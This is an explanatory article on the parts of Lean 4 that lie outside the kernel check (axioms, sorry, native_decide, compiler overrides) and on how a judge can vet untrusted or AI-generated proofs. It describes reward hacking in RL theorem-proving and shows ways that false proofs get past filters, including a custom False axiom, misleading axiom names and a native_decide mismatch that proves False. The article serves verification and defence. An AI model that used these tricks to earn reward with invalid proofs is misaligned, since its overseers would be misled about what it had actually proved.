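# Lean 4 features that extend trust beyond the kernel, and how to check generated proofs that may use them

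## How Lean decides that a proof is valid

Lean 4 is a programming language and proof assistant. Its users write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and the software checks every step. Leonardo de Moura began the project at Microsoft Research in 2013, and a nonprofit, the Lean Focused Research Organization, now develops it. Mathematicians check research results in Lean, and engineers prove properties of programs in it. AI developers use it to verify proofs that language models write, and to train those models.

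In Lean, a proof can be found by any method, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof against the rules of a fixed logic. The notes for MIT's *Lecture 14* (2026) compare a Lean proof to a cryptographic certificate and describe the design they share as "a small trusted checker facing potentially untrusted search". However, other code determines which statement and which proof reach the kernel, and Lean lets the author of a file change much of that code.

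### From source text to a stored theorem

Here is a one-line theorem from the official manual, in The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms*:

```lean
theorem simple_equality (P : Prop) : (P ∨ False) = P := or_false P
```

It states that for any proposition P, the proposition "P or False" is equal to P. The statement comes before the `:=` and the proof comes after it. The proof applies `or_false`, a lemma from Lean's library, to P.

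The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* sets out what happens next. The parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, which records how the symbols group together but gives them no meaning yet. Macro expansion then rewrites convenient syntax into more basic syntax, so that `P ∨ False` becomes `Or P False`. After that the elaborator, the part of Lean that produces the full terms of the logic, fills in whatever the author left out. In this case it has to work out that the two sides of the equality are propositions rather than, say, numbers. Out come two terms:

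```lean
∀ (P : Prop), @Eq Prop (Or P False) P   -- the statement
fun (P : Prop) => or_false P            -- the proof
```

(The `@` makes every argument explicit.) Both terms belong to the same small language. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents an independent checker for Lean and gives a simplified grammar with six forms: variables, universes such as `Prop`, references to named constants, function application, functions, and "for all" types. The proof above uses every form except the last.

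Lean can express statements and proofs in the same language because it treats propositions as types. Every term in Lean has a type. The number 5 has type `Nat`, and a proof of a proposition is a term whose type is that proposition. A proof of "for all P, Q(P)" is a function that takes any P and returns a proof of Q(P). Checking a proof is therefore type checking, which is also how a compiler rejects code that adds a number to a string.

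To check `simple_equality`, the kernel looks up `or_false` in the environment, Lean's store of everything accepted so far, and finds the type `∀ p, (p ∨ False) = p`. Applying the lemma to P gives a proof of `(P ∨ False) = P`, and wrapping that in a function of P gives a term with the type that the theorem states, so the kernel accepts it. The two types don't have to be written identically, because the kernel may unfold definitions and compute on both sides. This is why `1 + 1 = 2` needs no lemma. The kernel relies on the environment's entry for `or_false` and does not recheck that lemma's proof.

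Lean then adds the new theorem to the environment. At the end of the file, it saves everything the file contributed to a compiled `.olean` file, in the same layout the data had in memory. When another file imports this one, Lean loads the saved data directly, without a new kernel check. Separate tools can replay the stored declarations through a fresh kernel.

In practice, Lean interleaves these stages. It parses one command, elaborates it and does any kernel checking it needs before parsing the next. Each command can change the state in which the next one is parsed, including the grammar, so a file can add notation, macros and elaborators that take effect from the following command onward. Lean community's *Overview*, a chapter of a guide to writing such extensions, gives a toy example with three new commands, `red`, `green` and `blue`. One macro rewrites `red` to `green`, another rewrites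 `green` to `blue`, and an elaborator for `blue` prints "finally, blue!", so typing `red` prints that message. The same mechanism gives mathematicians their familiar symbols, but because the kernel receives a term and never handles the text, a reader cannot tell from a theorem's text alone which term was checked.

### Why tactics need no trust and the kernel does

Most people write proofs with tactics rather than as bare terms. Tactics are commands that transform the open goals until none remain. An author could have written `by simp` instead of `or_false P`, where `simp` is a tactic that rewrites a goal using a large collection of lemmas marked for that purpose. Some tactics are thousands of lines long, and any tactic can have bugs.

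A bug in a tactic matters little, because a tactic does not certify anything. It assembles a proof term, which the kernel checks like any other. If `simp` applied the wrong lemma, the resulting term would have the wrong type and the kernel would reject it. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, the worst outcome of a tactic bug is a confusing error message, not an incorrect proof. The same applies to mistakes by a neural network that writes tactics, as long as the kernel checks the resulting proof terms.

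Tactics are metaprograms, meaning Lean code that runs while Lean processes the file. They can read and write files on the machine, and Lean's internals are open enough that a metaprogram can add a theorem to the environment without sending it through the kernel. The kernel check therefore protects against errors in ordinary tactics, which try to build a proof term and may fail, but not against code that a person or training process has shaped to get around the check.

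The trusted base is all the code and assumptions that must be correct for an accepted proof to be valid. At its centre is the kernel, which its developers deliberately kept small. The kernel has no termination checker and does not guess missing arguments, because the elaborator has to finish that work beforehand. Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel across all of that version's releases. For Lean 4, the developers added fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and other features to the kernel, which introduced some soundness bugs.

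The most recent serious case is from July 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) documents a bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that let a malicious metaprogram get a proof of `False` past the kernel. The kernel skipped part of the type check for certain nested inductive types. The developers fixed the bug in that release, so a proof accepted by an older version of Lean deserves less confidence than one accepted by a current version.

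### Axioms, `sorry` and what `#print axioms` reports

A flawless kernel would still accept whatever follows from the assumptions in the environment, and users may add assumptions. An axiom is a constant with a type and no definition. Because propositions are types, declaring an axiom whose type is some proposition creates a proof of that proposition from nothing. The kernel checks that the axiom is well formed. It has no means of checking that the axiom is true, or that it is consistent with the others. A small variation on the manual's own example shows how quickly this can go wrong, and the command in its third line exposes it:

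```lean
axiom absurdity : False
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := absurdity.elim
#print axioms two_eq_five
-- 'two_eq_five' depends on axioms: [absurdity]
```

The only error is in the first line. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because anything follows from `False` and the proof term correctly derives 2 = 5 from it.

Lean comes with three axioms for ordinary mathematics. `propext` makes equivalent propositions equal. `Classical.choice` produces an element of any type that has one, which permits classical reasoning. `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in a quotient, as when the fractions 1/2 and 2/4 become one number. Mathematicians routinely use all three, and a theorem that depends on no other axioms meets the usual standard for a theorem in Lean.

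The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. It looks up the definition or proof of each constant in the proof term, then does the same for the constants it finds there, until none are left. For `simple_equality` it reports `propext`, which appears in neither the statement nor the proof but comes in through `or_false`.

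That thoroughness makes it useful against `sorry`. Users write `sorry` where a proof is still missing, and Lean then accepts the theorem with a warning instead of an error. It fills the gap with an axiom, `sorryAx`, which yields a term of any type. Lean also inserts `sorryAx` when a proof fails with an error, so that it can continue with the rest of the file. A theorem whose proof uses `sorryAx` may be true or false. In one of the manual's examples, the axiom appears in a "proof" that 4 equals 2 + 1 + 1, which is true.

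Someone who looks only at the theorem in question can miss a `sorry`. Suppose the theorem has a complete proof that cites a lemma whose own proof is `sorry`. Lean gives no warning on the theorem, and its editor puts a blue double check mark beside it because the kernel accepted the proof given what was in the environment. Searching the submitted file for `sorry` also fails if the lemma is in an import. `#print axioms` on the theorem reports `sorryAx` whether the lemma is in the submitted file or an import.

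The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains what the other axioms in the list mean. An axiom with `_native` in its name means that Lean ran compiled code and accepted the result as fact, as the tactic `native_decide` does. Any other axiom beyond the standard three is a custom one, and the theorem is only as trustworthy as that axiom.

### The two versions of a definition

Lean is both a logic and a programming language, so a definition has to give the kernel a term it can unfold during a proof and the compiler a program it can run. Lean derives the term and the program from the same source, but they are different objects. Answering Murrills's question *What is the kernel, really?* (2023) on the Lean community's chat server, Henrik Böving said that the path splits after the elaborator, with one branch going to the kernel and the other to the compiler.

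Recursion shows the difference best. This function from the manual keeps every other element of a list:

```lean
def everyOther : List α → List α
  | [] => []
  | [x] => [x]
  | x :: _ :: xs => x :: everyOther xs
```

The compiler receives the function in roughly this form, with the call to itself in the last line. The kernel's language has no functions that call themselves. If Lean accepted a function on the natural numbers with the equation f(n) = f(n) + 1, some number would equal its own successor, and one could then prove anything. So the elaborator translates `everyOther` into an expression built from recursors. These are fixed principles that come with each data type and can only work through a value piece by piece until nothing is left, so any function translated this way must terminate.

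Lean's developers keep the two versions apart because recursors would make compiled programs slow in ways that are hard to predict. The split also lets programmers write functions that the logic does not allow. If the function f above is marked `partial`, Lean compiles it, and it loops when run. The kernel gets only an opaque constant of the right type, about which nobody can prove anything interesting. Functions marked `unsafe` bypass the kernel entirely.

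By contrast, the kernel checks proofs, but the compiler leaves them out of the program. The manual's function `nextOdd` returns a number and a proof that it is odd, and that proof depends on all three standard axioms. Axioms have no code to run, but the function still runs because the compiler generates no code for proofs.

The elaborator proves a lemma for each line of `everyOther`, showing that the kernel's recursor version satisfies the equation the author wrote. No such theorem connects the compiled program to the kernel's term. Their agreement depends on the compiler being correct and on nobody having told it to substitute other code. This doesn't affect ordinary proofs, because the kernel uses its own version throughout. It matters when a proof takes the result of running a program as evidence.

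### What a judge has to establish

Someone who receives a proof from an untrusted source needs to know whether its statement is the one requested, whether the kernel checked the proof, and what the proof assumes.

Each of these questions has to be answered separately. The theorem `two_eq_five` has the statement it appears to have, and the kernel checked it, but it assumes something false. A file that proves `True` under the name of a famous conjecture passes the kernel and uses no axioms, but it has the wrong statement. If a metaprogram adds a bogus theorem to the environment without a kernel check, the statement can be right and the axiom list clean even though no valid proof exists. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a tool that marked a proof PASS if it compiled with no errors and no unproved statements. The team added a separate comparison with the original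 theorem because complete code that compiled could still contain an altered statement.

Lean can establish that a formal statement has a proof. No software settles whether the statement captures what its author meant, so a person who can read it has to judge that.

The work needed to answer the three questions depends on where the proof came from. The manual distinguishes honest from malicious proofs. The author of an honest proof is trying to write a valid one. The proof and the tactics it uses may contain mistakes, but it contains no code whose only purpose is to circumvent the system, such as the option `debug.skipKernelTC`, which turns off the kernel's type check. A malicious proof is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine. The manual puts "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs" in this category. For everyday honest work, it considers the editor's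 check marks sufficient, with `#print axioms` to catch gaps in the results the proof depends on. Wherever malice is possible, it recommends comparator, a tool that builds the submission in a sandbox and compares it with a trusted copy of the statement.

A language model needs no bad intent to write a malicious proof, because training on Lean's verdict can produce the same behaviour. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) starts from a scheme in which the model writes a group of attempts at one theorem, and each earns a reward of 1 if it passes Lean and 0 if not. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then scores each attempt as (reward − mean) / standard deviation, with both statistics taken over the group. If one attempt in eight passes, it scores about +2.6 and the others about −0.4, and the update makes every token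 of the passing attempt more likely. The scores are the same if that attempt passed by a trick, so the model tries the trick more often and collects more reward for it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of checker errors on arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors mostly just slowed learning, whereas a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" drove true accuracy to nearly zero. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) used a toy model with 64 multiplication problems and found that, at moderate learning rates, a wrong answer accepted on a single problem died out because it was still penalized on the other 63. At one of those rates, a wrong answer accepted on all 64 raised the share of rewarded answers that were wrong by 60 percentage points. A Lean trick that closes any goal works on every theorem, so training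 is likely to amplify it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training record, including the reward curve, has the same distribution whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, so detecting the trick takes a separate check on some of the proofs that passed.

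## Deciding whether to accept proofs by compiled evaluation

When `#print axioms` lists a name containing `_native`, a judge has to decide whether to accept a compiled program's answer as part of the proof. Many honest authors write such proofs because some true statements take more computation than the kernel can handle. Lean's developers changed how these proofs work in 2026, and some checks written for older versions no longer detect them.

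### Settling a claim by computation

Lean can't simply run a proposition to see whether it is true. It needs a procedure that decides the question, in the form of an instance of `Decidable`. The Japanese Lean guide lean-ja gives the definition:

```lean
class inductive Decidable (p : Prop) where
  | isFalse (h : Not p) : Decidable p
  | isTrue (h : p) : Decidable p
```

A value of type `Decidable p` says whether `p` is true and includes a proof of that answer. Lean's library has instances for common questions, such as whether two natural numbers are equal, but users have to supply instances for new notions they define. In an example from the lean-ja guide, the tactic `decide` at first fails to prove that 4 is even, because Lean has no instance for the guide's definition of "even". The guide proves that n is even exactly when `n % 2 = 0` and builds an instance from that fact. `decide` can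 then prove the claim by computing a remainder.

The Lean Language Reference's *Basic Classes* distinguishes `a == b`, a test that returns a Boolean (`true` or `false`), from `a = b`, a proposition that needs a proof. The function `decide` (which shares its name with the tactic) turns a decidable proposition p into a Boolean, and the lemma `of_decide_eq_true` turns a proof of `decide p = true` into a proof of p. To prove p by computation, Lean therefore needs a proof of `decide p = true`, which it can get in three ways.

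The Lean Language Reference has an example that adds the numbers from 0 to 1000:

```lean
theorem bigSum : (List.range 1001).sum = 500500 := by native_decide
```

With `decide` in place of `native_decide`, the elaborator would unfold the definitions of `range` and `sum`, do the additions, compare the result with 500500 and get `isTrue`. The kernel would then repeat the calculation when it checked the proof term. This adds nothing to the trusted base, but it is slow, and on a list this long it may hit Lean's recursion limit.

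With `decide +kernel`, the elaborator skips its own evaluation and the kernel does the calculation once. The kernel can also unfold definitions that the elaborator would not. The result is an ordinary kernel-checked proof with no extra axiom.

With `native_decide`, also written `decide +native`, Lean compiles the proposition's decision procedure to a program, runs it and accepts the result without evaluating the procedure in the kernel.

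`native_decide` is far faster than `decide +kernel` on real workloads. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (Kaufmann and Saccomani, 2026) compares the two on certificates for multiplier circuits. `decide +kernel` took 6.1 seconds on a circuit that multiplies 1-bit numbers, and on the 2-bit circuit it exceeded 40 GB of memory within about two minutes. `native_decide` took at most 0.2 seconds on both the 2-bit circuit and an 8-bit one.

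Kaufmann and Saccomani had to rewrite their checker before the kernel could run it. The kernel does well with functions that work through their input piece by piece. But many practical algorithms, such as merge sort, terminate because some measure of the input shrinks at each call, which the programmer proves. To evaluate these functions by reduction, Lean has to reduce the termination proofs too, and it often gets stuck. In *Proofs by computation*, a discussion on the Lean chat server, Mitra (2025) called this kind of recursion impractical with `decide` and asked for a tactic between `decide` and `native_decide`.

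Compiled evaluation can also fail on simple checks. In *Native decide performance on bounded forall problems*, Clune (2025) tried to prove with `decide +native` that every number below 2^20 becomes 0 when shifted right by 20 bits. A plain loop can check a million numbers quickly, but `decide +native` crashed with a stack overflow. It compiles whatever procedure the `Decidable` instance supplies, and that procedure may be inefficient.

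### The design up to Lean 4.28

Until early 2026, the kernel itself called compiled code. Kyle Miller set out the steps in a chat discussion, Rothgang's *Linter for native_decide* (2025). To prove p, the tactic first added a definition, `auxdef : Bool := decide p`. It then gave the kernel a lemma stating p, with this proof:

```lean
of_decide_eq_true (Lean.ofReduceBool auxdef true rfl)
```

If the kernel accepted the lemma, the tactic used it as the proof of p. The middle part of the term relied on three special constants:

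```lean
opaque Lean.reduceBool (b : Bool) : Bool
axiom Lean.ofReduceBool (a b : Bool) : Lean.reduceBool a = b → a = b
axiom Lean.trustCompiler : True
```

`reduceBool` returns its argument, but it is opaque, so the kernel cannot unfold it. Instead, the kernel had a special rule for evaluating it. When the kernel reached `Lean.reduceBool auxdef`, it ran the compiled program for `auxdef` and replaced the expression with the result. If the result was `true`, then `rfl` (the proof that two sides agree by computation) proved `Lean.reduceBool auxdef = true`. From this, the axiom `ofReduceBool` gave `auxdef = true`, the equation the proof needed.

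The axiom `trustCompiler` asserts only `True`, and its purpose was to appear in axiom lists. Hanson (2026), in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?*, showed that the hidden body of `reduceBool` mentions `trustCompiler`, so anything that used `reduceBool` was supposed to list `trustCompiler` among its axioms. According to the Lean Language Reference's release notes, however, a bug for a time kept Lean from collecting axioms that other axioms referred to, so the list for a `native_decide` proof could omit `trustCompiler`.

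In this design, the real assumption was the kernel's special rule, which neither axiom stated. `#print axioms` showed only that some compiled program had run somewhere in the proof or its dependencies, not which program or how many. Lean also lets authors tell the compiler to substitute other code for a definition, and Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, pointed out that the axiom covered all such substitutions too. Carneiro called the tracking "pretty much useless from a trust perspective" except for confirming that the axiom is absent.

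Independent checkers could not verify these proofs either. They have no access to Lean's compiler, so they cannot reduce `Lean.reduceBool auxdef`, and `rfl` fails.

### One axiom for each computation

Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced a different design in February 2026, which the developers had discussed as RFC 12216 and implemented in pull request 12217. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0* (2026) documents its release on March 27. The kernel no longer has to run anything. Instead, the tactic calls a function named `nativeEqTrue`, which Lean's documentation describes: it takes a Boolean expression `e` with no free variables, compiles and runs it, checks that the result is `true`, and adds an axiom that states `e = true`. For `bigSum`, that axiom is in essence

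```lean
decide ((List.range 1001).sum = 500500) = true
```

and `of_decide_eq_true` does the rest. If the program returns `false`, the tactic fails and Lean adds no axiom.

Breitner gave the `#print axioms` output for a test theorem, `bv_axiomCheck`, under each design. The theorem uses `bv_decide`, a tactic that also relies on compiled evaluation. Both lists contain the three standard axioms, and the remaining entries are:

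```text
Before:        Lean.ofReduceBool, Lean.trustCompiler
Since 4.29.0:  bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5
```

The axiom's new name includes the names of the theorem and the tactic, and clicking it in the editor leads to the line that added the axiom. A reader can also display the axiom's statement, an equation that shows exactly which computation the proof assumes. An independent checker can now treat that equation as an ordinary axiom and verify the rest of the proof.

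The computed fact is still an assumption. The compiled program runs once, during the build, and a later replay through a fresh kernel accepts the equation from the stored file without running the program again. So a clean replay is no evidence that the program returned `true`, or that it ran.

The change also affects anyone who filters proofs automatically, because the names to look for depend on the version:

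| Lean version | How compiled evaluation appears in `#print axioms` |
|---|---|
| up to 4.28 | `Lean.ofReduceBool`, `Lean.trustCompiler` |
| 4.29 to 4.34 | a name containing `_native` from the standard tactics; the old names if a proof calls the deprecated constants directly |
| 4.35 onward | a name containing `_native`; the old constants no longer exist |

A filter that rejects only `Lean.trustCompiler` would let through every ordinary `native_decide` proof since Lean 4.29. This mistake is easy to make because the Lean Language Reference for version 4.30.0 still told readers to look for that name. A filter that accepts only `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` works in all of these versions.

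### Why honest authors use it

The main customer for compiled evaluation is `bv_decide`, a tactic for statements about fixed-width binary numbers, which are everywhere in software and hardware. Here is a lightly rewritten example from Lean's documentation, where the operators are bitwise "and", "exclusive or" and "or" on 64-bit numbers:

```lean
theorem and_add_xor (x y : BitVec 64) :
    (x &&& y) + (x ^^^ y) = x ||| y := by bv_decide
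```

Trying every pair of inputs would take 2^128 tests. According to Lean's module documentation, the tactic instead turns the goal into a circuit of logic gates, using a translation that its developers proved correct in Lean. It then turns the circuit into clauses that can all be true together only if the claim has a counterexample, and runs the SAT solver CaDiCaL to search for an assignment that makes them all true. If the solver finds one, the tactic reports the counterexample. If none exists, the solver writes a certificate in the LRAT format, and a checker written in Lean checks it.

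Each step of a certificate adds a clause and names the earlier clauses that justify it. Szeider (2026) works through a small example with six clauses in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*. Two of them are "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", so "x₁ or x₂" must hold whether x₃ is true or false. Together with a third clause, "x₁ or not x₂", that forces x₁ to be true. The other three clauses force x₁ to be false in the same way. The last step derives the empty clause, which no assignment of values can satisfy, so the six clauses cannot all be true.

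Users don't have to trust the solver, because a wrong certificate fails the check. They also need little trust in the checker, because its developers proved in Lean that the clauses have no solution if it returns `true`, and the kernel checks that theorem once. `bv_decide` runs compiled code only for the remaining step, which is to establish that the checker returns `true` on this particular certificate.

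Szeider's measurements show why the kernel can't perform this last step at scale. The mathematical library Mathlib has a command, `lrat_proof`, that builds a kernel proof with a step for each line of the certificate. It ran out of memory on a 63 MB certificate. Szeider's tool, which uses compiled evaluation, turned the same certificate into a theorem in 16 seconds. The tool's largest completed import concerns a colouring problem. The number 312 is the smallest n for which every red and blue colouring of the numbers from 1 to n contains three evenly spaced red numbers or eighteen evenly spaced blue ones. The certificates came to 25.9 TB, and the final theorem depends on 914,425 native axioms.

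Szeider argues that a million such axioms require the same trust as one, since all of them have the same form and rely on the same compiler and runtime. Merging the evaluations would shorten the list without reducing what a reader has to trust. This seems right about the compiler, but each axiom still has to state the right thing.

Kaufmann and Saccomani use `native_decide` more sparingly. Existing tools could separately certify the algebra and the SAT reasoning behind a multiplier circuit, but no checker connected either certificate to the circuit file. Kaufmann and Saccomani wrote a reader for the circuit format in Lean, so that the final theorem is about the circuit in the file. They then combined all the checks into a single Boolean function. The kernel verified the general theorem that if the function returns `true`, the circuit multiplies correctly, and `native_decide` evaluates the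 function once per circuit. They certified all 192 designs in a benchmark of 64-bit multipliers, each in under seven minutes, and each theorem depends on the three standard axioms and one native axiom. An earlier attempt, which proved each algebraic step as its own theorem with an ordinary tactic, took 80 seconds even on an 8-bit certificate. *Automating Bitvector and Finite Field Equivalence Proofs in Lean* (2026) likewise uses `bv_decide` for its binary arithmetic.

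Other uses are for convenience. In *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof*, Iskander and Kirah (2026) verify a method for protecting cryptographic hardware against attackers who measure its power use. The kernel checks all their theorems except one instance about random numbers. A 12-bit generator produces 4,096 values, but the encryption standard ML-KEM needs a number below 3,329, so the hardware takes the remainder. The theorem states that two of the values give remainder 0 and only one gives remainder 767, so 0 is exactly twice as likely as 767. They proved this with `native_decide` and acknowledge that `decide` would also work, but more slowly.

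### Judging an axiom by its name or its statement

A checker with a list of permitted axioms usually matches axioms by name. In early 2026, Mathlib's daily run of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, permitted the three standard axioms and `Lean.trustCompiler`. When Hanson asked why it permitted `Lean.trustCompiler`, the answer was that Lean's core library mentions the axiom in the definitions of `reduceBool` and its counterpart for natural numbers, and that permitting it did no harm. Nanoda never runs compiled code, so for nanoda the axiom means only `True`.

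With Lean's own kernel, a list that allowed `trustCompiler` would have let through a proof by compiled evaluation that avoided the name `ofReduceBool`. Robin Arnez showed in that discussion that one can prove the content of `ofReduceBool` as a theorem, with `trustCompiler` as its only axiom. The name and statement of `trustCompiler` were the same in both programs, but only Lean's kernel had the special rule.

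Since version 4.29, Lean has generated a new axiom name for each use of compiled evaluation, so a list of exact names is a poor way to permit it. Accepting any axiom whose name contains `_native.native_decide` would permit these proofs, but it would also let a hostile submission use a false axiom with a matching name. Before the redesign, Carneiro warned that naming axioms after tactics would help with tracking but not against an adversary.

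The axiom's statement is much better evidence. A genuine native axiom has the form `e = true`, where `e` is a Boolean expression with no free variables. The judge can reject anything else and then evaluate `e` with a trusted copy of Lean, which catches an axiom whose program returned `false` or never ran. The compiled program may still disagree with the kernel's definition of `e`, which substituted code can cause.

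A judge that checks the axioms one at a time can miss that they contradict each other. Szeider describes a case where this happened without any dishonesty. The empty-hexagon theorem states that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Szeider re-solved the underlying SAT problem, split into 312,418 cases. The 174 TB of certificates were too large to store, so Lean read each one while the solver was still writing it. An early version of the tool represented the incoming data by a single opaque constant, and each axiom stated that the checker refuted one case when given that constant. Every run had returned `true` and every name was genuine, but a constant has only one value, and no single stream of data can refute every case, so the axioms could not all be true together. Szeider does not claim the theorem. The tool now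 declares a separate constant for each import.

A judge should therefore also reject an expression `e` that contains an opaque constant or axiom introduced by the submission. An expression built only from ordinary definitions has one definite value, so correct equations about such expressions can't contradict each other.

In the discussion of Breitner's announcement, Eric Wieser suggested giving the axioms their own type. A native axiom from `bv_decide` would have the type `BVDecideAxiom b`, where `b` is the Boolean expression, instead of `b = true`. Readers would recognise the type, and Lean's developers could attach an explanation to it. This would help honest users, but someone could declare an axiom of type `BVDecideAxiom false`, so a judge would still have to inspect `b`.

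### Forbid, label or allow by tactic

The simplest policy is to forbid compiled evaluation by accepting only the three standard axioms. The judge then doesn't have to rerun any programs or read any generated axioms, and every independent checker can verify the whole proof. The rule has to apply to the proof's axiom list rather than its source text, because a search for `native_decide` misses `decide +native`, the longer form `decide (config := { native := true })`, and `bv_decide`.

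Rejecting compiled evaluation also rejects some valid proofs. For small finite facts, such as Iskander and Kirah's, the author can usually switch to `decide +kernel` and wait longer. The 64-bit multiplier proofs currently have no such alternative. Between these extremes, an author can sometimes restructure the computation so that the kernel can run it. Szeider notes that the tool lean-smt does this, with a checker that the kernel evaluates and no added axiom.

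For a reward check in training, forbidding compiled evaluation seems clearly the best default. Rejecting valid proofs that use it loses some training signal on problems that need heavy computation, but accepting invalid proofs is worse, because a model that finds a way to get one accepted can reuse it to earn reward on many theorems.

A second policy is to accept the proof and label it with the computations it assumes. This suits a person evaluating a single result, who can read each native axiom's statement and decide whether it matters. The label should come from `#print axioms` rather than from the author's description. For example, Iskander and Kirah state clearly in their text that one instance relies on compiled code, but the caption of their summary table describes all the theorems as kernel-verified. For a library maintained over time, The Lean Language Reference recommends `#guard_msgs`,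 which can make the build fail if a theorem's axiom list changes, so that a dependency update can't introduce compiled evaluation unnoticed.

The third policy allows compiled evaluation only through particular tactics. The Lean Language Reference describes uses inside honest tactics such as `bv_decide` as "generally trustworthy". This policy adds the compiler and the standard library's annotations to the trusted base, but the base stays fixed and people have reviewed it. If a submission uses `native_decide` directly, however, its own definitions can supply the program that runs.

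This reasoning assumes that the approved tactic produced the axiom, but the axiom's name doesn't prove that when the author is untrusted. The judge can check by running `bv_decide` on the same goal in a clean copy of Lean, with the goal and its definitions taken from a trusted source. This doesn't require solving the problem again, because a variant of the tactic reads a saved certificate and skips the solver. The generator then supplies data that a known program checks, as CaDiCaL does. Setting this up takes more work than either of the other policies and is probably worthwhile only where many of the theorems concern circuits or machine arithmetic.

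## When compiled code differs from the definition the kernel sees

A native axiom is true only if the compiled program gives the same answer as the kernel's definition would. Normally it does, but authors can tell the compiler to use different code, and Lean's own libraries do this for speed. If that code gives even one wrong answer, a proof by compiled evaluation can use it to prove any statement.

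### Replacing or hiding a definition

Lean defines addition on the natural numbers by counting up one step at a time. This makes theorems about addition easy to prove, but a program that added large numbers this way would be far too slow. The definition therefore carries the annotation `@[extern "lean_nat_add"]`, which makes compiled programs call a fast C++ function instead (Jam, 2021, *Bypass lean functions with lean functions at runtime?*), while the original definition still applies in the logic.

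The annotation `implemented_by` does the same with a replacement written in Lean. This example is adapted from Lean's documentation:

```lean
unsafe def sameImpl (xs ys : Array Nat) : Bool :=
  ptrEq xs ys || xs == ys

@[implemented_by sameImpl]
def same (xs ys : Array Nat) : Bool := xs == ys
```

The kernel's definition is just `xs == ys`, which compares the arrays element by element. The compiled program first checks whether both arrays are at the same memory address and, if so, skips the comparison. This shortcut is harmless, but Lean doesn't check that a replacement agrees with the definition. According to the documentation, an incorrect replacement makes it possible to prove `False` with `native_decide`.

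`csimp` is safer because the author has to prove that the two functions are equal. Lean's developers used it when they redefined the Boolean operations `and`, `or` and `not` in a form that the kernel evaluates much faster but the compiler doesn't support (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026). The `csimp` theorems direct the compiler back to the old definitions. According to Lean's documentation, a `csimp` theorem affects only code compiled after it, so earlier code may still call the original function. The equality proof can also depend on `sorry` or a false axiom. In the chat thread *Type theory of lean 4* (Cheval, 2022), Mario Carneiro warned that an auditor could lose track of that dependence.

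Lean also has three keywords that limit what the kernel receives. One of them, `opaque`, declares a constant whose value the kernel never unfolds. The constant's type must have at least one element, so declaring it can't by itself prove anything false. Programmers often attach a replacement to an opaque constant to let ordinary code perform a low-level operation, such as printing a value's memory address. The replacement can't contradict the definition, because the kernel can't use the definition to compute anything, but the replacement's results can still contradict each other if they differ between runs.

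`partial` is for recursive functions that the programmer can't or doesn't want to prove terminate. The Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions* gives the example of `nextPrime`, which tries one number after another until it finds a prime. The search always ends, but proving that in Lean takes work. The kernel checks that the function's body has the right type, then discards it and keeps an opaque constant. One can still prove that two functions that call `nextPrime` are equal, provided the proof doesn't depend on what `nextPrime` returns. Native evaluation can also establish that `nextPrime 7` is 11, which the kernel cannot compute.

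`unsafe` removes the remaining restrictions. Unsafe code can treat a value of one type as if it had another, or read memory addresses. Theorems can't refer to an unsafe function, and any function that calls one must be marked `unsafe` too. `implemented_by` provides a way around this rule. In the example above, `sameImpl` is unsafe, but `same` is an ordinary function that theorems can mention.

| Feature | What the kernel has | What compiled code runs | What can go wrong with native evaluation |
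|---|---|---|---|
| `extern` | the definition | a function in C or C++ | the two disagree |
| `implemented_by` | the definition | another Lean function, possibly unsafe | the two disagree |
| `csimp` | the definition | a function proved equal to it | the equality proof uses a false assumption |
| `opaque` | a constant it can't unfold | the hidden value or a replacement | the replacement varies from run to run |
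| `partial` | a constant it can't unfold | the recursive function | the proof asserts facts that the kernel can't check |
| `unsafe` | nothing that a theorem can use | the function as written | it enters ordinary code through `implemented_by` |

These features can't make a false statement provable unless the proof uses native evaluation, because the kernel doesn't run the replacement code. A judge who accepts only the three standard axioms doesn't need to look for overrides to trust the logic.

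A bad override can still do damage while Lean builds the file. Lean's array access can take a proof that the index is in range instead of checking the index at run time. In *soundness bug*, Carneiro (2023) gave an example in which a number is defined as 0 but its replacement returns 6. The proof that the index is in range is valid, but the program reads past the end of a three-element array. The kernel runs in the same process during the build, which is one reason to repeat its check in a separate process.

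### From one wrong answer to any theorem

Suppose that for some function `f` and input `x`, the kernel's definition gives `a` and the compiled program gives `b`. A proof can then contain these steps:

```lean
have h₁ : f x = a := by decide +kernel   -- from the definition
have h₂ : f x = b := by native_decide    -- from the compiled program
have h₃ : a = b := h₁.symm.trans h₂
```

If `a` and `b` are different, `h₃` is false, and Lean can derive `False` from it and then any proposition, including ones unrelated to `f`. Whoever writes the proof chooses `x` and can pick an obscure input, so years of correct behaviour on ordinary inputs are little protection.

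In December 2025, cmlsharp (2025), in *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)*, reported such an input for `Array.foldl`, a function that combines the elements of an array. Lean's developers have since repaired it. Here is the example in slightly different form, followed by the command that exposes it:

```lean
theorem foldl_mismatch : False := by
  have h₁ : #[1, 2, 3].foldl (· + ·) 0 (stop := 5) = 6 := by rfl
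  have h₂ : #[1, 2, 3].foldl (· + ·) 0 (stop := 5) = 0 := by native_decide
  exact absurd (h₁.symm.trans h₂) (by decide)
#print axioms foldl_mismatch   -- the list includes Lean.ofReduceBool
```

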